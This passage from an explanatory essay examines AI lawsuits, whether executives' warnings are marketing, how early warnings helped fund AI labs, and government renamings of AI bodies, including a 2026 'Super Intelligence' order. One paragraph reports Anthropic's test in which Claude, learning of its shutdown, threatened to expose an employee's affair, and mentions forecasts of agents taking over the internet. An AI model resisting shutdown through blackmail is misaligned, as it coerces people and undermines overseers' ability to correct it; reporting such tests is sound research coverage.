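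These companies would have been sued even if they had said less. The non-profits also rely on cyberattacks that AI agents had carried out, which would have happened whatever anyone said in interviews. Hindustan Times notes that Florida sued OpenAI in June for the opposite reason, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

| Plaintiffs in 2026 | What they object to | How they use leaders' statements |
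|---|---|---|
| Florida (June) | OpenAI sold an unsafe product | As false reassurance |
| Chatbot subscribers (September) | Four companies agreed to slow down | As signs of an agreement |
| Four non-profits (November) | Five companies keep building dangerous systems | As proof that they knew the danger |

If the November suit succeeds, it would hurt the companies far more than the other two suits would, because it would stop them from building the better models their investors are paying for. It is also the most ambitious of the three, since a judge would have to halt an entire industry's research under a law about business practices.

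### Are the warnings marketing?

Some people in Silicon Valley say that Amodei exaggerates the dangers of AI to help his business. The charge resembles the AI Now Institute's complaint that predictions of catastrophe make a product sound powerful, but Anthropic has a second commercial motive, because frightening descriptions of AI make a careful supplier more attractive. It presents itself as the responsible supplier, which appeals to companies that want to avoid an embarrassing accident, and businesses provided about 80% of its revenue in late 2025.

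Amodei replied in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, an account of a November 2025 television interview. He said his concerns were genuine. "Some of the things just can be verified now," he added, while others would depend on the future, and Anthropic would not always be right. His reply is most convincing for claims that other laboratories can test, such as the blackmail result. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude control of an email account at an invented company, where it learned that it was about to be shut down and that the one employee who could prevent this was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him. Anthropic says most of the rival models it tried did the same.

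Outsiders can check some near-term forecasts once their dates pass, though they cannot check the chance of a catastrophe this way. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. By autumn 2027, it should be much clearer whether he exaggerated.

He also helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, which counts against the idea that he invented his concerns to sell Claude. If the September essay was an advertisement, it hurt the company by drawing an antitrust suit and an attack from the president just before the company went public, though he may have misjudged the reaction. He may also believe what he wrote and still find that it helps sales, in which case he and his critics are both partly right. His motives don't settle whether the warnings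 are true, because a company can profit from describing a real danger.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026 that talk of the end of the world had done a lot of damage and was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. In 2025, he had accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of thinking AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei angrily denied saying anything like that.

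Huang's complaint implies that warnings repel money, and the marketing charge implies that they attract it. Both could be true if warnings reduce total investment in AI but shift more of it to the company that gives them. Suppose investors would have put $700 billion into AI, with 10% of it going to Anthropic. If warnings cut the total to $665 billion but raised Anthropic's share to 15%, Anthropic would get about $100 billion instead of $70 billion, and everyone else would get less.

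There is little evidence for Huang's claim that the warnings discourage investment. Investment in AI companies nearly tripled in the first nine months of 2026, although it might have grown even faster without the warnings. Huang's own company, Nvidia, was among the investors in Anthropic's private share sale in November. Nvidia sold AI chips when Huang made the complaint, so his interest in optimism about AI was as clear as Amodei's interest in a reputation for care.

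Warnings could also deter investors indirectly, through politics. WGCU reported that technology shares fell after the November midterm elections because investors expected the new Congress to restrain the industry. Executives' warnings may have increased support for restraint among voters and politicians, but so did data centres, a major campaign issue, and a summer of hacking by AI agents.

### Did early warnings pay for AGI?

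More uncomfortably, people who fear AGI may have helped to finance it by warning about it. Anyone who warns that superintelligence might kill everyone also implies that somebody might be able to build it, and a rich listener may decide that it would be safer if he controlled it.

OpenAI is the strongest example of warnings of catastrophe bringing in money. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to him that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. (The email became public years later, in Musk's litigation against OpenAI.) That December they and several others announced OpenAI, with pledges of $1 billion.

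In 2023 Altman tweeted that, in his opinion, Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, but he may have enjoyed teasing a critic, and he did not estimate how much less money would have been raised without Yudkowsky.

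The sums were also smaller than the announcement implied. OpenAI later said that its non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million of this, in a 2017 grant intended mainly to win influence over safety, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. So a funder worried about AI knowingly helped fund a company that was trying to build AGI. From 2019 onwards, Microsoft invested more than $13 billion, about a hundred times what all the donors gave. Microsoft was buying access to technology, but without the donors there might have been no OpenAI to invest in.

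People often tell a similar story about DeepMind. When somebody wrote that Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel had funded the company, Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has given large sums to research on the dangers of AI, called the sentence "moderately misleading". He had taken no part in the first main funding round. His investment fund joined the two later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. At the price Google is thought to have paid in 2014, that stake was worth between $5 million and $6.5 million.

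Tallinn's stake was 1%, so it is hard to argue that DeepMind depended on his money. His support may have helped more than the money itself if it reassured other investors, but nothing in his own account indicates that it did. Yudkowsky probably made more difference by introducing DeepMind to Thiel, its first large investor, though Thiel was not investing mainly out of fear.

Anthropic fits the claim better than DeepMind does. Its founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, and many people who feared AGI encouraged engineers to join them. Tallinn led the company's first major funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. That is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic had raised by June 2026, but it came when the company had no product. It helped build the company that later investors bought into.

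AGI research might have continued without the warnings. Google had started its own large neural-network project by 2011, before it bought DeepMind, and its researchers invented the transformer in 2017. Without OpenAI, Google would have had less reason to hurry and might have kept its chatbots private for longer. The warnings may well have led more companies to compete and brought powerful AI forward by some years, though we can't know how many. They also changed who was in charge, since two of the leading laboratories were founded by people who said they were afraid of what they were building.

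## How foundations and governments respond to names

Foundations and governments do not expect a profit from AI, but they care what people call it because foundations want good applicants and governments want public support. Several have changed a name while keeping most of the same staff and work, so comparing them before and after the change is easier than comparing two companies with different founders.

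| Who made the change | Old name | New name | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A non-profit research institute | Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | January 2013 |
| British government | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | February 2025 |
| US Department of Commerce | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 |
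| Open Philanthropy | Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence (a grant programme) | Navigating Transformative AI | October 2025 |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | AI Safety Consortium | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium | May 2026 |
| US executive branch | Artificial intelligence | Super Intelligence | September 2026 |

### The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

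In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, which ran courses on new technology. The institute also agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations, as MIRI (2013) announced the following month. According to *The Singularity Wars*, a post about the sale, the university bought the whole "Singularity" brand as well as the conference.

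The institute gave up its old name because of the sale, and the feedback it had gathered on possible names helps explain why it chose such a plain new one. According to MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013), researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also advised a very general name, because an organisation's work can change. When supporters worried that "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" did not explain what the institute did, MIRI answered that this was an advantage.

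That is direct evidence that a name matters to the technical audience, but researchers only said how they would feel, which may differ from what they would do if offered a job. Some supporters had also found the word "singularity" embarrassing in front of academics, who tended to confuse the institute's research with grand predictions of exponential change.

MIRI had begun to change its work before it changed its name. *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) describes a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research, and the institute featured that research on the front page of its new website. A supporter who welcomed the new name online thought it sounded more technical, but remarked that the same people were still doing the same things.

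By July 2022, MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, almost $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The new name was one of several changes that could explain this funding. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists others under Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute from 2011 to 2015. He made it more professional, turned it towards research, and improved its relations with AI researchers and with the effective altruism movement, whose members try to give where their money does the most good. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, after asking outside researchers to review some of MIRI's technical papers. A funder that checks work this carefully is unlikely to decide based on a name,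 although the old name might have made some of those reviewers less willing to help.

### A foundation that did not want to seem opposed to technology

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, renamed its AI programme partly because some people had concluded from its grants that it opposed AI, or technological progress in general. The foundation pointed out that it was also a major funder of scientific research. It wanted room to support work on the benefits of transformative AI too, and thought that describing such work as reducing "the risk of humanity missing the highest-upside outcomes" would be unclear. Two smaller reasons were that the new name was shorter and described what the foundation was for instead of what it was against.

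The foundation did not announce any change in its grants. It said that the vast majority of the work it funded still aimed to prevent catastrophes, because markets neglect this work, competition gives companies a reason to invest too little in safety, and governments had been slow to respond. Existing calls for proposals stayed open on the same terms. The foundation expected to broaden its funding over time, and it had already decided to consider grants for the benefits of AI when it chose the new name, so a later increase in such grants would not necessarily be a result of the name.

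The name could still affect who applies. A biologist who wants to use AI to speed up drug trials would probably have ignored a programme about "potential risks", but might look at one about "navigating" a transition. But the new name doesn't indicate that most of the money goes to preventing disasters. People who want the danger stated plainly would see that as a loss, especially since many newcomers take "transformative AI" to mean something much smaller than a second industrial revolution.

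### Two governments drop the word "safety"

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, saying the new name reflected its focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, help with making chemical and biological weapons, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. They added that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

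The American government also had a political reason. Joe Biden had issued an order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in 2023, and the Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal it, calling it dangerous and accusing it of imposing "radical left-wing ideas". Trump repealed it after taking office. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the department's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the center's main role looked much the same. It would still evaluate models for risks, develop voluntary standards and negotiate voluntary agreements with companies.

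NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, had already changed the wording it used with outside researchers. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent partners in its AI safety consortium a revised agreement that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. NIST now asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In the earlier version, it had encouraged work on whether models discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth, so the revision changed the work NIST wanted as well as the terms it used.

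The partners had signed a cooperative research agreement, which lets an American agency share its staff, equipment and laboratories with a partner but not pay the partner. The revision therefore took no grants away, but researchers who disliked the new terms risked losing access to NIST and influence over its standards.

In May 2026 NIST took "safety" out of the consortium's name too. It cited the group's "newly expanded goals", which included AI innovation and adoption, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). The consortium had grown from about 200 members to about 280. NIST did not require them to reapply but asked them all to sign an amendment accepting the changes. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six new task groups, including one on risks and impacts, one on the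 bias and limitations of generative tools, and one on chemical and biological security. Several subjects formerly called AI safety therefore continued under more specific names. How much of the work continued is harder to judge, because NIST had never published records of what the consortium did in its first two years.

### The order of 29 September 2026

In September 2026, Trump held an online vote on a new name for AI, writing that many people found "artificial intelligence" inaccurate and "very ineloquent". He offered three alternatives but soon withdrew "Supreme Intelligence", which was losing badly, and blamed its resemblance to the name of the Supreme Court. That left "Superior" and "Extreme", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Superior’ or ‘Extreme Intelligence’?*. He eventually chose a different name, telling the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would use "super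 intelligence" and that he hoped other countries would use it in theirs.

On 29 September, hours after a lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders, he signed the executive order that the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text, which has four main provisions:

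- Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, and must not acknowledge the old terms.
- They do not have to alter existing regulations, contracts or grants.
- "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already defines as "artificial intelligence", unless Congress or the president changes the definition.
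- The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects what the technology can now do.

In the order, Trump justified the new name by arguing that today's leading systems do far more than imitate parts of human intelligence, and far exceed what scientists imagined when they named the field. That is true of the leading systems, but the existing legal definition also covers much simpler ones. It includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. An email spam filter meets that description, so the order applies the name "super intelligence" to it as well as to a model that can prove new theorems.

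In speeches, Trump gave the simpler reason that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Public opinion was also a political problem for him. In a Quinnipiac University poll from the same period, 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

### How agencies and companies responded

Federal agencies had to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The State Department sent its staff a memo about the change, and the White House put "SI.gov" in huge letters on its AI website, although the address was still ai.gov. NASA drew up a four-phase plan that runs into December, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. "Generative AI" became "generative SI", and employees could not add "formerly known as AI" to explain the new term. One planned change to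 NASA's computer systems was likely to break other software that connects to them. In a recorded meeting, a member of the communications staff objected that super intelligence and artificial intelligence "are already separate things" and that swapping the terms would confuse people. Terms such as "machine learning", "large language model" and "chatbot" remained acceptable.

Companies could choose whether to use the term "Super Intelligence". Leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a voluntary safety pledge at the White House with the term in its title, but they did not agree to use it elsewhere. Lawler (2026) reports in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that some companies planned to say "SI" when dealing with the president or the federal government, while others didn't expect the term to spread further. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was more enthusiastic.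 When he said "AI" by mistake at the White House, he corrected himself and promised, "I am going to get good at this." He had also begun calling data centres "superintelligence factories".

On third-quarter earnings calls, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, used the term "superintelligence". Microsoft, Amazon and Google's owner, Alphabet, kept saying "AI", according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Zuckerberg's use of the term is weak evidence that the order worked, because Meta had been using it since June 2025 and had named its AI team Meta Superintelligence Labs. Amazon kept saying "AI" even though its founder, Jeff Bezos, had praised the new term on Fox News three weeks earlier, on the grounds that nobody wants an artificial sweetener.

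Musk went furthest, saying on 4 October that he would rename SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, as SpaceXSI. SpaceX then reported results for a "Super Intelligence" segment, which rents out computing capacity and runs the chatbot Grok. The segment had revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter and overtook the satellite internet service Starlink as the company's largest business, according to Asianet Newsable. The new name can have had little effect on these results, because the quarter ended on 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order, and customers had paid for nearly all of the computing while it was still called AI.

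Companies that want federal contracts or lighter regulation had good reason to please the president. Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026) quotes his 8 October post, which said the White House considered anyone who used the old term to be "THE ENEMY". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, instead ordered state agencies to say only "artificial intelligence". A contractor that advises both NASA and a Californian agency on the same software may now need two versions of its report.

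### What the public made of it

In the week of the order, the polling company YouGov asked Americans which term was better for the technology. "Artificial intelligence" won by 53% to 9%, as Lawler reports. People had known that term for decades and the other for a few days, so familiarity must explain part of the gap. The gap had not faded much two months later, when CNN's data analyst Harry Enten found "artificial intelligence" ahead in all 50 states in a month of Google searches. Searches are a crude measure, though, because people who want to use AI usually type the name of a product.

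Enten also thought the new name could backfire. The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* reports that in a CNN poll that September, 88% of Americans said they worried about AI becoming smarter than humans. The name "super intelligence" suggests that it already has. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample about a "super intelligence data centre" in their community and the other half about an "artificial intelligence data centre". With 1,000 people in each half, the poll would probably detect a difference of six percentage points or more. If the new name is as helpful as Trump hopes, opposition in the half that hears it should be well below 73%.

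### A word that was already in use

David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the advocacy group Evitable, objected that "superintelligence" already had a meaning. According to The Free Press Journal, he told the San Francisco Standard that it refers to AI so far beyond human ability that it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to control. Other academics thought the term exaggerated what existing systems can do. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called it "just marketing", according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*.

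The complaint about exaggeration has become weaker as AI has improved, and may continue to. Krueger's complaint does not depend on how good AI is, because people who warn about superintelligence need a word for systems that nobody could control, and they lose that word if the government also uses it for spam filters.

The confusion was visible by November. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain to readers that he was not using the word as Trump does, to mean AI in general. The article also quotes Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wants to "ban artificial superintelligence". Someone who knows only the official usage could think she wants to ban every chatbot. A bill would define its own terms, so a court could probably work out what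 it covered, but many voters will hear only the slogan.

Some critics suspect that the new name also changes the argument about whether to build such systems. Talking Points Memo's opinion piece *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* argues that once officials say America should lead in superintelligence, people stop asking whether to build it and ask only how to win the race. This may be true of officials, who have to use the word every day. But the administration opposed regulation and spoke of beating China long before it adopted the new name, and polls don't show that the public has become calmer.

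### Whether money followed the names

In every case so far, the policy decision came before the name or along with it. The Singularity Institute had turned to research, Trump had repealed Biden's order, and Open Philanthropy had decided to look at a wider range of grants. The names themselves therefore probably had little effect on funding, and the grants that American agencies have announced since September are further evidence of this.

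The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, launched a $100 million programme of "AI Infrastructure Hubs" in August 2026. On 27 October it offered money to help schoolchildren enter the Presidential SI Challenge, which had been called the Presidential AI Challenge until two weeks earlier. MeriTalk's *NSF Offers Up to $100K in Funding for Presidential AI Challenge* (2026) reports that most eligible applicants already held AI-related grants from the NSF's education directorate. They could request up to 20% of their original award, capped at $100,000. The funding offered under the new name was therefore available mainly to people the NSF had already funded under the old one.

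The NSF also plans to spend up to $75 million over five years on "Super Intelligence-Native Instruments", according to *NSF Launches Major STEM Initiatives*. The instruments are for a network of automated laboratories that scientists can use remotely. This is new spending under the new name, but it extends a network the NSF was already building, and the agency would have had to use a different name if it had announced the instruments in August.

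Researchers can lose funding when officials use a word to find grants they want to cancel. In early 2025 American newspapers reported that NSF staff were searching awards for words such as "diversity" and "women", and within months the agency had cancelled more than a thousand grants. The officials objected to the subject and used the words to find it, so different wording might have got the same project past the search but not past a careful reading. Nothing similar has happened to grants that mention "artificial intelligence". The September order protects existing grants, and it binds agencies, not applicants.

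Applicants may change their language anyway. *The Latest Front in the Reality Wars*, in the newsletter Savage Minds, predicts that federal contractors will rewrite their sales presentations and universities with federal grants will retitle their courses, without anyone ordering them to. Researchers did something similar in the AI winters, when they stopped saying "artificial intelligence" to avoid putting funders off. But NSF applicants have a difficulty that contractors do not. Officials who report to the president manage the programme, but other scientists review the proposals, and many of them would take "super intelligence" as a boast or a political statement. The safest choice is probably a technical term that NASA still allows. An applicant who writes that she will use machine learning to predict floods offends neither officials nor reviewers, and tells both what she plans to do.

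Private companies may have less freedom. In late November Trump wrote that Paul Atkins, chairman of the SEC, the securities regulator, would soon make the new term mandatory, but he did not say for whom. Imposing it on companies' filings would be awkward for Atkins, because the SEC has fined firms for telling investors that they used AI when they did not. If it made a company describe an ordinary film-recommendation program as "super intelligence", it would be requiring a claim that any investor who knew the older meaning would consider false.
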